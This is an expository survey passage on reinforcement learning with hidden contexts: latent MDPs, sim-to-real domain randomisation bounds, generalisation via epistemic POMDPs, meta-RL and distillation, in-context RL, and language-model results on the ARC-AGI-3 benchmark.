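The theorem's bound improves on an exponential dependence on episode length only when episodes are very long. The example has only 1,024 sequences of ten actions. Ignoring logarithms and the accuracy factor 1/ε², the bound falls below 2^H only when episodes exceed about 275 steps.

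In 2021, Kwon and colleagues proved a lower bound of order (SA)^M, which is 400 in this example, so the true requirement could be far smaller than 10⁴⁶. At least some of the gap between the two bounds comes from the proof method. For an ordinary MDP, the same method gives a bound of order H⁶S³A³/ε², and the 2024 paper notes that better bounds are known. The paper leaves the gap for latent MDPs as an open problem.

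The theorem also does not account for computation. In every round, the algorithm searches pairs of surviving models and all memoryless policies. If each step has two possible rewards and ε is 0.1, the list has on the order of 10⁴⁰⁰ candidate models. The last step assumes an exact planner for latent MDPs, and exact planning is PSPACE-hard. The paper describes practical methods as an unexplored challenge.

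### Regret and later work

If an agent explores first and then commits to the policy it found, the 1/ε² guarantee implies learning regret of order K^(2/3), up to logarithms. With the numbers from the example, this bound doesn't rule out losing all the reward in every episode until K exceeds 10⁴⁸.

The 2024 paper left open whether regret of order √K is possible in general latent MDPs, with a factor polynomial in S and A for fixed M, and no later work appears to have settled it. The difficulty is that LMDP-OMLE learns from segmented policies, which switch abruptly and take random actions. An agent with low regret has to follow a good history-dependent policy in most episodes, and the proof doesn't show how to learn enough from those episodes.

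Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, studied the related problem of using a fixed log of episodes to estimate how well some other history-dependent policy would do. They first show that it isn't enough to look up what the new policy would have done in the logged episodes. Suppose two policies differ only after 20 left actions in a row, and the next action decides the whole reward. A log of random actions contains such a run about once in a million episodes, so the two policies nearly always look identical.

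Fitting a model to the log and simulating the new policy in it avoids this problem. Zhang and Jiang prove that polynomially many episodes are enough if the log comes from memoryless policies with good coverage and later observations carry enough information about the hidden state. This agrees with the 2024 result that memoryless policies can provide the data for evaluating history-dependent ones, but doesn't replace it, because some latent MDPs fail the condition on later observations.

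The guarantee for logs collected by history-dependent policies assumes that each single observation carries enough information about the hidden state. The problem is conjectured to be intractable under the weaker condition on later observations. An agent aiming for √K regret would face a similar difficulty, since most of its data would come from history-dependent policies.

Other recent papers apply the same ideas to related problems. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026), which recovers a mixture from unlabelled trajectories, proves that if two models agree on all sequences up to a certain length, they agree on all longer sequences too. As with the coins, that length depends on the size of the models. *Learning Mixtures of Linear Dynamical Systems via Hybrid Tensor-EM Method* (2025) covers systems with continuous states. It uses moments to find a starting model and expectation-maximisation to improve it, much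 as in the latent bandit experiments.

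## How much is lost when a policy trained across many environments meets a new one?

Real robots are slow to train and easy to break, so engineers often train them in simulation. No simulator matches the real machine exactly, and a policy that relies on the simulator's friction or motor strength may fail on the robot. To deal with this, engineers use domain randomisation. They choose a range for each uncertain quantity, such as friction, mass or sensor noise, and draw new values at the start of every training episode. They train one policy to do well on average, then run it on the real robot without further training.

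In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) randomised only the look of the scene. They trained an object detector on simulated images with unrealistic random textures. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter. By 2018, researchers were randomising the physics too. OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to manipulate objects, and other groups used the same approach for legged robots.

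### From random simulators to a latent MDP

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, point out that domain randomization trains a policy in a latent MDP, where each setting of the physics is one environment. They assume M equally likely simulators, one of which matches the real system exactly, and assume that training finds the best history-dependent policy for them.

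Deployment is different, because the real robot has only one friction coefficient and it doesn't change between episodes. What matters is therefore the loss in that one environment. If r is the real environment, the simulation-to-reality gap of a policy π is

gap = V*ᵣ − Vᵣ(π).

The trained policy's average gap over the M simulators exactly equals the value lost because the context is hidden. No gap can be negative, so the gap in any single simulator is at most M times that loss.

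The gap can be that large. With ten pulls of the always-or-never levers, an optimal policy that doesn't know the environment gets 0.5 fewer wins on average than one that does. A policy that starts on the left and switches after a loss misses no wins in environment 1 and one in environment 2. A policy that instead chooses its first lever by coin flip misses 0.5 wins on average in each. Both are optimal on average across the two environments, so training could produce either one.

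### How the gap grows with the length of the episode

Chen, Hu and colleagues assume that the agent can always recover from a bad move: in every simulator, for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in at most D steps on average. Without this condition, the gap can grow in proportion to the episode length H, as it does when the first pull of one lever disables the other.

With the condition, and with at most 1 reward per step, they prove the following bounds, up to constant factors:

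| Case | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| Any two simulators differ by at least δ₁ for some state and action | at most D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ₁) / δ₁⁴ |
| The simulators may be arbitrarily similar | at most D √(M³ H log(MH)) |
| The worst set of simulators, for any policy | at least √(DMH) |

Here δ₁ is again twice the total variation distance.

If the simulators are clearly different, the bound on the gap hardly grows with the episode length H. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) tightened this bound by removing H from the squared logarithm. With ten simulators, lengthening the episode from 1,000 steps to a million raises the new bound by a factor of 1.75. The original bound rises about fourfold if there are also 50 states and δ₁ is 0.8.

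If the simulators can be very similar, the gap can grow as √H, though the loss per step still shrinks. The two-lever example shows where the square root comes from. With separation δ between the levers, the loss from hidden context is at most 1/(2δ), however long the episode. It is also at most δH/2, which is what an agent loses by guessing on every pull. The agent identifies the context quickly when δ is large and loses little per mistake when δ is small. The two limits are equal at δ = 1/√H, so the loss can't exceed √H/2 for any δ, which is 5 for an episode of 100 pulls.

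### Where the bounds come from

Nobody knows exactly what the trained policy does. Chen, Hu and colleagues therefore design a simpler policy whose loss they can calculate, and use the fact that the trained policy is at least as good on average. For clearly different simulators, the simpler policy works like a knockout tournament:

1. It picks two of the remaining simulators and finds the state and action for which they differ most.
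2. It goes there repeatedly, takes the action and records what happens. It doesn't know the fastest route, because that depends on the real environment, so it tries each simulator's fastest route in turn for 2D steps. One of these is right for the real environment and gets there in time with probability at least one half. A visit therefore takes at most about 4MD steps on average.
3. After enough visits, it eliminates the simulator that gave the results the lower probability.
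4. When one simulator is left, it follows the optimal policy for that simulator.

There are M − 1 eliminations, and each visit takes on the order of MD steps, which gives a factor of DM². The third factor of M comes from converting a bound on the average loss into a bound for a single environment. If the simpler policy loses at most C in every simulator, the trained policy, which is optimal on average, also loses at most C on average, but it may lose as much as MC in one simulator. The simpler policy therefore has a better guarantee for the real robot.

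This tournament doesn't work for simulators that are nearly identical. The simpler policy relies on optimism, as OMLE does. It follows the optimal policy for the most rewarding remaining simulator and drops that simulator only when its accumulated prediction errors are too large to be due to chance. As long as the predictions are accurate, the agent earns about as much as it would in that simulator, so it doesn't need to identify the real one.

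The policy needs memory in both cases. Without it, the gap can grow in proportion to H, as it does with the always-or-never levers.

The bounds are too loose to predict how well a particular robot will do. With ten simulators, D = 20 and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound for similar simulators exceeds the total available reward unless the episode lasts more than about 7 million steps, or 40 hours at 50 decisions per second. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate with H, apart from a logarithmic factor, but differ by a factor of about M√D.

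The theory also leaves out much of robotics, where motor commands are usually continuous. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that all known bounds of this kind assume a finite set of actions. The paper's controller for a pole on a cart was trained in simulation and runs on the real system without fine-tuning.

### Wide ranges and rare environments

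Friction can take any value in an interval, so the number of possible simulators is infinite. Chen, Hu and colleagues extend their bound to this case by replacing M with two quantities: a measure of how complicated the family of simulators is, and the probability that a random draw lands close to the real system. The main term of the bound is divided by this probability, so if one draw in a hundred resembles the real system, the term is multiplied by 100. Widening the parameter ranges makes them more likely to include the real system, but it also makes training episodes that resemble it rarer.

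An example from the same paper shows how the policy that is best on average can do badly in a rare environment. An agent chooses between two levers 100 times. The left lever gives an average reward of 0.5 in all 405 simulators. The right lever gives an average of less than 0.25 in 404 of them and 1 in the last. Compared with the left lever, a single pull of the right lever loses at least 0.25 in each of the 404 simulators, or at least 101 in total, while finding the better lever in the last simulator could gain at most 50. The policy that is best on average therefore never pulls the right lever. Averaged over all 405 simulators, its expected total reward is only 50/405, or about 0.12, below that of an agent that knows which simulator it is in, but the shortfall is 50 if the last simulator is the real one.

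Averaging over environments is a particular problem for safety. Suppose a robot is allowed at most one collision per hour. A policy that causes none in nine simulators and ten per hour in the tenth meets this limit on average. *SPiDR* (2025) points out more generally that domain randomisation doesn't guarantee safety in the real system. It derives a pessimistic upper bound on the real safety cost that accounts for differences between the simulators and reality.

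### Narrowing the range with real data

Engineers often have some records of the real robot, which standard domain randomisation does not use. Fickinger and colleagues study a version that fits a normal distribution over the physical parameters to these records, choosing the mean and spread that give the recorded transitions the highest probability. The agent then trains on simulators drawn from this distribution.

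The theorems show that as the records accumulate, the mean converges to the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero. In the limit only one simulator is left, so there is no hidden context. The theorems don't give a rate of convergence, so an engineer can't use them to work out how much data is enough.

The proof requires the records to cover situations in which the parameters matter. If a robot never moved, its records would fit any value of friction. Fickinger and colleagues show that without this coverage, the estimate converges to the set of distributions that fit the records equally well. That set can include a distribution concentrated on a single wrong value, and the fitting method doesn't favor a wide range over it, so the engineer would need to keep the range wide by hand.

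*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) cites earlier work in which just 20 to 50 real episodes substantially improved a pendulum controller trained with randomisation. It also cites a study in which pushing the simulated robot with random forces was competitive with adapting online when the simulator was wrong. The paper itself keeps the learner and the task fixed and varies the amount of real measurement against the width of the random range.

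According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), Fujinami and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for linear systems, domain randomisation approaches the best possible data efficiency as the amount of data grows.

### When the agent sees everything but has trained on too little

A simulator can produce as many training environments as the engineers want. In other tasks, the agent can train on only a fixed set of environments and must then act in new ones.

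*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that feeds the otters in a zoo. The robot can find them by looking through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or by reading a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map from the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows works better.

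The map shows where the otters are, so nothing is hidden in this task. But many rules for reading maps fit the training zoos, and the robot hasn't seen enough maps to determine which rule is correct for a new one.

Ghosh and colleagues model this uncertainty as an epistemic POMDP. Bayes' rule gives each possible environment a probability, based on a prior and the training data. At the start of each episode, the model draws an environment according to these probabilities and keeps it hidden from the agent. If the prior is right, a policy's average reward in this model equals its expected reward at test time. The epistemic POMDP is therefore a latent MDP in which the set of environments may be infinite and the weights express degrees of belief, as they did for the finch experts.

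### Guessing the label of a picture

One example is a guessing game in which the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to choose its type from ten labels. A wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, and the agent tries again with the same picture, up to 20 times. A correct guess ends the episode.

Suppose the agent sees a new picture and gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average number of wrong guesses depends on its strategy:

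| Strategy | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely label every time | 8 |
| Choose one of the three labels at random every time | 2 |
| Choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of its probability | 1.68 |
| Try the labels in order, starting with the most likely | 0.5 |

The last strategy is the best possible, but it requires memory. An agent without memory that picks label y with probability q(y) needs 1/q(y) guesses on average when y is correct. Its overall average is the sum of p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the probability that y is correct. Since the q(y) must add up to one, this sum is smallest when p(y)/q(y)² is the same for every label, which makes q(y) proportional to √p(y).

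Standard reinforcement learning leads to the worst strategy in the table. Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, a common algorithm, on 10,000 pictures. The agent always picks the same label for the same picture, so if its first guess is wrong, it repeats the mistake until time runs out. They compared it with an agent that guesses at random after a first mistake and one that works through the labels by elimination. All three did equally well on the training pictures, so success there didn't require the agent to learn what to do after a mistake. Both alternatives did better on new pictures.

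### Policies that are nearly always right, and random ones

A policy can be optimal in 99% of the possible environments and still do worse on average than acting at random. Suppose switching gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of environments and −199 in the rest, while staying always gives 0. An agent that always switches averages 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1 per step, while one that chooses between the two actions by coin flip averages −0.5.

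Adding randomness everywhere isn't a reliable remedy, because an agent should act randomly only where it is unsure. Suppose a maze has 20 forks in a row, and the exit is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. Every other end sends the agent back to the start. An agent without memory should flip a coin at the first fork and then keep turning the same way, which finds the exit on half of its attempts. If it also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, its success rate falls to 0.5 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 7%.

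### Tests on new game levels

Ghosh and colleagues built a practical algorithm, LEEP, on this idea. It trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each for straying from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. As a result, it spreads probability across several actions only where the four disagree.

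The tests of LEEP used four games from Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full range. LEEP scored higher than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO got worse on new levels as training went on and ended below a random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

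Four policies trained separately, without the penalty for disagreement, did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so the penalty mattered. The experiments support acting randomly when unsure. But LEEP's combined policy has no memory, so the experiments don't measure how much an agent would gain by learning from its mistakes during an episode.

*When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that, when uncertain, queried a language model for the next move. The agents had to cross a frozen lake while avoiding holes, and for each map size they trained on a third of 300 layouts. On maps of the same size as those in training, querying the model brought no consistent improvement over PPO alone, which scored 0.93 out of 1 on 6 × 6 maps and 0.79 on 8 × 8. On transfer tasks, PPO with the language model scored 0.95. Language models alone scored close to zero on the test maps, so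 the benefit came from combining the two.

### How many training environments are enough?

*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that trains on environments drawn from a distribution and then meets a new one from the same distribution. The policies are memoryless, so the agent can't adapt within an episode. Total reward per episode is at most 1.

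If the agent can't adapt between episodes either, no amount of training guarantees a nearly optimal result in each new environment. When environments require opposite actions, any fixed policy may lose at least half the available reward on average. Ye and colleagues conclude that when large losses are unacceptable, finding a training environment close to the real one matters more than training on a diverse set.

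A more modest goal is to match the best single policy on average. The agent then needs on the order of HSA/ε² training environments, up to logarithmic factors. With H = 10 steps, S = 50 states, A = 10 actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 500,000. If a smooth formula with 100 adjustable numbers describes the policy, about 10,000 are enough. These counts don't depend on how many environments exist, even if there are infinitely many. But the best single policy can be a low benchmark, because it is chosen only from memoryless policies.

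### What pre-training saves when the agent can keep learning

Ye and colleagues also consider an agent that stays in the new environment for K episodes and can change its policy between them. They compare it with an agent that knows the environment from the start. Without earlier training, the known regret bound is of order √(SAHK).

During training, their algorithm, policy collection-elimination, learns a good policy for each of many sampled environments and tests every policy in all of them. It keeps a small collection that includes a nearly optimal policy for almost every environment, along with the reward each policy should earn. In the new environment, the agent starts with the policy that has the highest predicted reward. If the actual rewards differ from the prediction by more than chance would explain, it discards that policy and tries the next.

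Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is of order √(CK), where C is the smallest number of environments whose total probability exceeds 1 − 1/√K. This rate no longer depends on the number of states and actions. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

The advantage can shrink as K grows, because the list has to cover more of the rare environments. Suppose five environments have a total probability of 97%, and another 1,000 share the remaining 3% equally. For 1,000 episodes, the list must cover about 96.8% of the probability, so C is 5 and the bound is about 71. The bound without training, for the same numbers of states, actions and steps as before, is 2,236, which is more than the total reward available. For 10,000 episodes, the list must cover 99%, so C rises to about 670, and the bounds are about 2,600 with training and 7,100 without.

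In the long run, the benefit of training can almost disappear. Ye and colleagues construct a family of environments in which, as K grows, even an agent that knows the exact distribution has at least a sixteenth of the regret of an agent that knows nothing about it. They suspect that the true fraction could be close to one. Training gives the agent a fixed amount of information, which its experience in the new environment eventually outweighs.

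## Do trained neural agents learn to infer the hidden environment?

The bounds for domain randomisation assume that training finds the best history-dependent policy for the set of simulators. In practice, engineers train a neural network through many small adjustments, and they need not build contexts or beliefs into the process. Whether the network still learns to infer its environment depends on the training method and how much memory it has.

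### Why maximising reward favours inference

A network that takes the current state and a record of the episode so far, and outputs a probability for each action, is a history-dependent policy. If every training episode takes place in a newly drawn environment, training maximises the same weighted average reward as in a latent MDP. The network never sees the context, so its average reward can't exceed the hidden-context optimum. An agent that plans with its belief achieves that optimum, so a network that reaches this maximum must match that agent's average reward.

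This does not show how the network does it. With the 0.75/0.25 levers, a network could store a count of how far the evidence favors one environment over the other, without ever calculating a probability.

*Meta-trained Agents Implement Bayes-optimal Agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) examined recurrent networks trained on small prediction and bandit problems whose optimal solutions could be calculated. The networks behaved much like the optimal agents, and the internal states of the two corresponded closely enough that one kind of agent could approximately simulate the other.

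Trained networks may do less well on larger problems, partly because their memory is limited. Suppose a network can retain only its last pull and the result. It can stay after a win and switch after a loss, which picks the better lever with probability 0.75 on every pull after the first. Over ten pulls it wins 6.125 times on average (0.5 + 9 × 0.625), compared with 6.65 for an agent that remembers every result and 5 for one that remembers nothing.

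Training can also get stuck. In the version with a lamp that shows which environment the agent is in, the best policy uses the first of its ten pulls to light the lamp and earns 6.75 in total. An untrained network can't read the lamp, so if it lights the lamp and then guesses, it earns 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, less than the 5 it would get by guessing on every pull. Early training therefore discourages the agent from lighting the lamp. Lighting it beats pure guessing only if the agent then follows it more than two ninths of the time.

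Finally, training shapes the network's behaviour only on the kinds of history that occur during training. A network trained on ten-pull episodes has not been trained to choose an eleventh pull. Training can also do little to improve its behaviour in rare environments, because they add little to the average reward.

### Recurrent networks, with and without an explicit belief

The most direct method is RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016. A recurrent network reads the latest state, action and reward at each step and updates an internal memory. After training, its weights stay fixed, so it can adapt to a new environment only through this memory. Researchers call the approach meta-reinforcement learning because the network learns from many tasks how to learn a new one.

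The agent usually gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory between them. The context stays the same, so all the attempts correspond to one episode of a latent MDP. This makes early exploration more valuable. In the always-or-never example where the first pull disables the other lever, an agent earns 5 on average in a single ten-pull attempt. On a second attempt, with both levers working again, it earns 10 because it remembers which lever was good.

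RL² trains the network only to maximize reward, not to predict the environment. The network therefore has to learn from reward alone both how to interpret the evidence and how to act on it, which is how the lamp problem arises.

VariBAD (Zintgraf et al., 2020) adds a separate training objective for inferring the environment from the evidence. An encoder network turns the history into a normal distribution over a few hidden numbers, and this distribution serves as the belief. A decoder network uses the numbers to predict the states and rewards of the whole series of attempts, including the part still to come. The policy receives the current state and the belief. The encoder can therefore learn what the lamp means from the few times the agent lights it by chance, even while lighting it still lowers the reward.

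However, an encoder can predict well without capturing what the agent needs to act well. If environments differ in wall colour and in the position of a small trap, the encoder may devote most of its capacity to wall colour, because that affects more of what it has to predict. A normal distribution may also be a poor fit for a belief divided between a few separate environments. And the encoder learns only from what the agent tries, so it can't learn what the lamp means if the agent never lights it.

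### Copying a teacher that sees the context

In a simulator, engineers know the context and can use it during training. In distillation, they first train a teacher that receives the context as input, then train a student that receives only the history to predict the teacher's actions.

A student that predicts the teacher's actions perfectly will average those actions over its own belief about the environment. If it assigns probability 0.75 to environment 1, it pulls left 75% of the time, although always pulling left would earn more. Over ten pulls of the 0.75/0.25 levers, this student earns about 6.40, compared with the hidden-context optimum of 6.65.

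The student can do much worse if it learns only from records of the teacher's episodes, a method called behaviour cloning. The informed teacher pulls the same lever ten times, so in these records each action after the first is the same as the one before. A student that sees its own past actions learns to repeat them and ignore the results. When it acts alone, it guesses once, stays with that lever and earns 5. Song and colleagues call this the latching effect. DAgger instead lets the student act during training and records what the teacher would have done in each situation, so the student's past actions no longer predict the teacher's action.

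DAgger still can't teach the student to explore, because an informed teacher doesn't need the lamp and so never recommends lighting it. If the first pull disables the other lever, the student earns 5 on average, although lighting the lamp first would earn 9. Tasks like this need hybrids that take more computation to train, such as the asymmetric actor-critic, in which the acting network learns from reward while a second network, which evaluates its actions during training, receives the true state.

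### When distillation beats learning directly

Song and colleagues compared distillation with direct reinforcement learning in problems that don't require such exploration, because most observations reveal the hidden state. In their model, an observation identifies the hidden state with probability at least 1 − f and can otherwise be misleading. The student receives the last n observations and the actions between them. The total reward of an episode is at most 1.

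If the hidden state changes deterministically, old evidence stays useful and the belief soon concentrates on one state. With unlimited training data, a student trained by a relative of DAgger then falls short of the teacher by at most

Cf + 2H√S (8f)^(n/2),

where C is a constant and S counts the hidden states. The first term comes from the early steps, when the student has little evidence, and doesn't grow with the length of the episode. The second shrinks rapidly as the window gets longer. With f = 0.01, 100 hidden states and 100 steps, it is 0.08 for eight observations and 0.007 for ten. For three observations it is 45, which guarantees nothing.

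Direct reinforcement learning has a similar guarantee without the first term. In both cases, the amount of data can grow exponentially with n.

Random changes in the hidden state can make distillation much worse. In the extreme case, the hidden state is drawn independently at every step, so earlier observations are useless and a longer window doesn't help. The student misjudges the state with probability about f at each step, and over an episode its behaviour differs from the teacher's by an amount of order fH, up to the maximum of 1. This case is easy for direct reinforcement learning, which only has to learn the best action for each observation, not reproduce a teacher that sees more.

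The context of a latent MDP never changes, which favours distillation. But a single observation rarely identifies the context, so these theorems don't apply directly. A short window also discards old evidence that is still valid.

In the experiments, the student controlled a simulated walker, dog and humanoid, normally using the last three images, while the teacher saw the true state. Without random disturbances, DAgger performed best on all three tasks and trained faster than direct reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning was competitive on the walker but not on the dog or humanoid.

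Song and colleagues then added random noise to every motor command of the humanoid and the dog, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Direct reinforcement learning did better than distillation at the higher noise levels. It also improved in some cases when given four images instead of two or three, while distillation did not.

When the student's environment had noise of 0.2, some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. This advantage disappeared when the student's environment had no noise. A teacher trained with strong noise may choose similar actions in similar states, so a student can copy it without telling those states apart.

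In a separate test, networks tried to predict the true state from up to five images. They predicted joint angles well but were poor at predicting how fast the limbs were turning, and their errors were largest in the first few steps. Song and colleagues caution that imperfect training could explain some of these errors. The hidden quantities in these tasks change from step to step, so the experiments are better evidence about general POMDPs than about inferring a fixed context.

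### Transformers that adapt from their history

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can look back over a long record of earlier attempts instead of compressing it into a fixed-size memory. When an agent uses such a record to improve at a new task without changing its weights, researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to train for it. Reinforcement pretraining maximises reward over many tasks, as RL² does, while supervised pretraining teaches the network to predict actions in recorded data.

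Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation, the best-known supervised method. The network trains on records of an ordinary learning algorithm improving at a task over many episodes, and learns to predict the algorithm's next action. It can therefore also copy the algorithm's inefficiency. With ten pulls of the always-or-never levers, an algorithm that tries each lever five times before choosing one earns 5, and so does a perfect copy, although an average of 9.5 is possible.

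According to Moeini and colleagues, most earlier meta-reinforcement learning agents work by task identification, which means they recognise which training task the new one resembles and act as they would there. This is sensible in a latent MDP, where every environment belongs to a known set. For in-context agents that also cope with tasks quite unlike those they were trained on, a common hypothesis is that the network runs its own learning algorithm as it processes the history.

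Moeini and colleagues tested whether such an agent can limit the harm it does while it adapts. One of their environments is a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal and, for example, 25 hidden obstacles. The agent sees only its own position. It finds the goal through the reward and the obstacles by stepping on them, and each step onto an obstacle counts as 1 unit of harm. The agent plays several episodes on the same map, and the average harm in each episode must stay within a limit set by the user.

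Their method, SCARED, is a form of reinforcement pretraining. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for every episode whose expected cost exceeds the budget. The size of the penalty depends on a multiplier λ, which changes after each update of the policy:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (highest expected episode cost − budget)),

where η is a step size. The penalty keeps growing as long as any episode is over budget. Under technical assumptions, Moeini and colleagues prove that a policy at which this process settles earns the most reward possible within the budget. The agent also receives the budget as an input, so a user can change it after training.

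In training, the goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre of the map, where the agent starts, but in the tests they were mostly near the edge. The sampling rule gives every layout some probability in both cases, so in latent-MDP terms the set of environments is the same but the weights are very different. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to place 25 obstacles, so the agent can't rely on having seen the same map before.

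As the agent played more test episodes, its reward rose and its cost fell. The same happened with simulated robots. A larger budget led to more reward, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. Algorithm distillation improved more slowly on the grid and didn't adapt safely in the robot tasks. With a four-legged robot, for example, its cost rose and its reward fell. Two methods that adjusted their weights during the tests also failed to adapt safely.

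The grid task tests fairly directly whether an agent infers the hidden environment, because the agent can do well only by working out the layout. SCARED also did better when it could use a longer history. But Moeini and colleagues compared it only with other learned agents, so the experiments don't show how close it came to the hidden-context optimum. The safety theorem doesn't guarantee that the budget will hold on new kinds of map, and because the budget limits average cost, individual episodes can exceed it.

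### Language models and withheld rules

A general-purpose language model usually hasn't trained on the specific set of environments it is tested on, so it has to rely on general knowledge. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 simple bandit problems, which are close to a pure test of inference because only the payoffs are hidden. The only set-up that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and a summary of the results for each action in place of the raw history. Summarizing the history is part of forming a belief, so GPT-4 didn't do all of the inference itself. These models are now several generations old.

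Developers can also train language models to explore. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a model on the reward from several attempts at the same task, much like RL². The model outperformed those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in Minesweeper, the box-pushing game Sokoban and other tasks. Minesweeper tests inference because the mines are hidden. In Sokoban the player sees the whole board, so success depends more on planning.

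ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is, and then reach it. The benchmark also measures how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so inefficient exploration counts against the agent.

Scores rose from near zero to the maximum within months. ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*, lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in early July 2026. Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% later that month (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November.

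A large part of the increase came from letting models keep their reasoning. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test software, or harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the model kept its reasoning and compressed older material instead of losing it.

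ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, now reports results from two setups. In the standard harness, a model keeps only its written notes from one move to the next. The provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning. The table combines ARC Prize's leaderboard with standard-harness scores for the newer models, which come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest score on the leaderboard |
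|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort with the provider adapter, but between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness. The games were equally unfamiliar in both cases, so the lower scores don't show that the model can't infer the rules. They also depend on how well it selects what to write down. The winning entry in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition addressed this problem by giving a model its complete history and letting it search that history with code.

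The records of play contain more direct evidence of inference. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own compact notation, which it used to track objects and plan moves. When it could also run code, it built models of individual games. In a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to predict the guards' patrols and another to check its predictions against what it observed.

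With the provider adapter, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so secondary figures like these are less certain than the main scores.

ARC-AGI-3 measures general skill at unfamiliar games, which includes inferring hidden rules. A model can fail because it plans badly or loses its notes, and it can succeed partly because it knows how games usually work. The games are also deterministic, so a single observation can settle a question that would take many samples in a noisy bandit. The hidden-context optimum can't be calculated because there is no known set of games with weights. The human baseline is only a rough substitute for that optimum, since the median person may use many more actions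 than necessary.

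## What happens when the assumptions about the hidden set are wrong?

An agent that plans with a belief relies on a list of possible environments, a weight for each one, and the assumption that the environment stays the same throughout an episode. In practice, people have to guess all three. An engineer picks a range for a robot's friction, and the finch managers took their four models from four experts.

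### Wrong weights

Suppose an agent follows the best policy for weights wₘ when the true weights are uₘ. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the agent's expected total reward is lower than that of the best policy for the true weights by at most H times the ℓ₁ distance between the two sets of weights, Σₘ |uₘ − wₘ|.

To prove this, let dₘ = Vₘ(π*) − Vₘ(π) be the difference between the two policies in environment m. The agent's loss is Σₘ uₘdₘ. Because π is the best policy for the assumed weights, Σₘ wₘdₘ can't be positive, so subtracting it can't make the loss look smaller:

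loss = Σₘ uₘdₘ ≤ Σₘ (uₘ − wₘ)dₘ ≤ H Σₘ |uₘ − wₘ|.

The last step holds because total reward lies between 0 and H in every environment, so dₘ lies between −H and H.

The loss can be as large as the bound. For example, an agent might get ten pulls of the always-or-never levers, with the first pull disabling the other lever. If it assumes equal weights, it has no reason to prefer either lever. If the true weights are 0.4 for environment 1 and 0.6 for environment 2, and the agent chooses the lever that is good in environment 1, it earns 4 on average instead of the 6 it would earn from the other lever. Each weight is off by 0.1, for a total error of 0.2, so the bound is 10 × 0.2 = 2, which equals the loss.

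If both levers keep working, the same mistake loses only 0.2, because the first result reveals the environment. Noisy evidence also corrects wrong weights, but more slowly. Suppose an agent with the 0.75/0.25 levers starts with a belief of 0.9 in environment 1 but is in environment 2. Its odds in favour of environment 1 start at 9 to 1, and each result that favours environment 2 divides them by 3, so it needs two more results favouring environment 2 than environment 1 to reach even odds.

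The bound guarantees little about a single deployment. A robot works in one environment, so that environment's true weight is 1 and the others are 0. If the engineer gave it a weight of 0.1, the ℓ₁ distance between the true and assumed weights is 1.8, and the bound exceeds the total reward available.

### An environment missing from the list

Bayes' rule can raise an environment's weight if it starts too small, but not if it starts at exactly zero. If the true environment isn't on the agent's list, the agent's belief must still sum to one over the environments that are.

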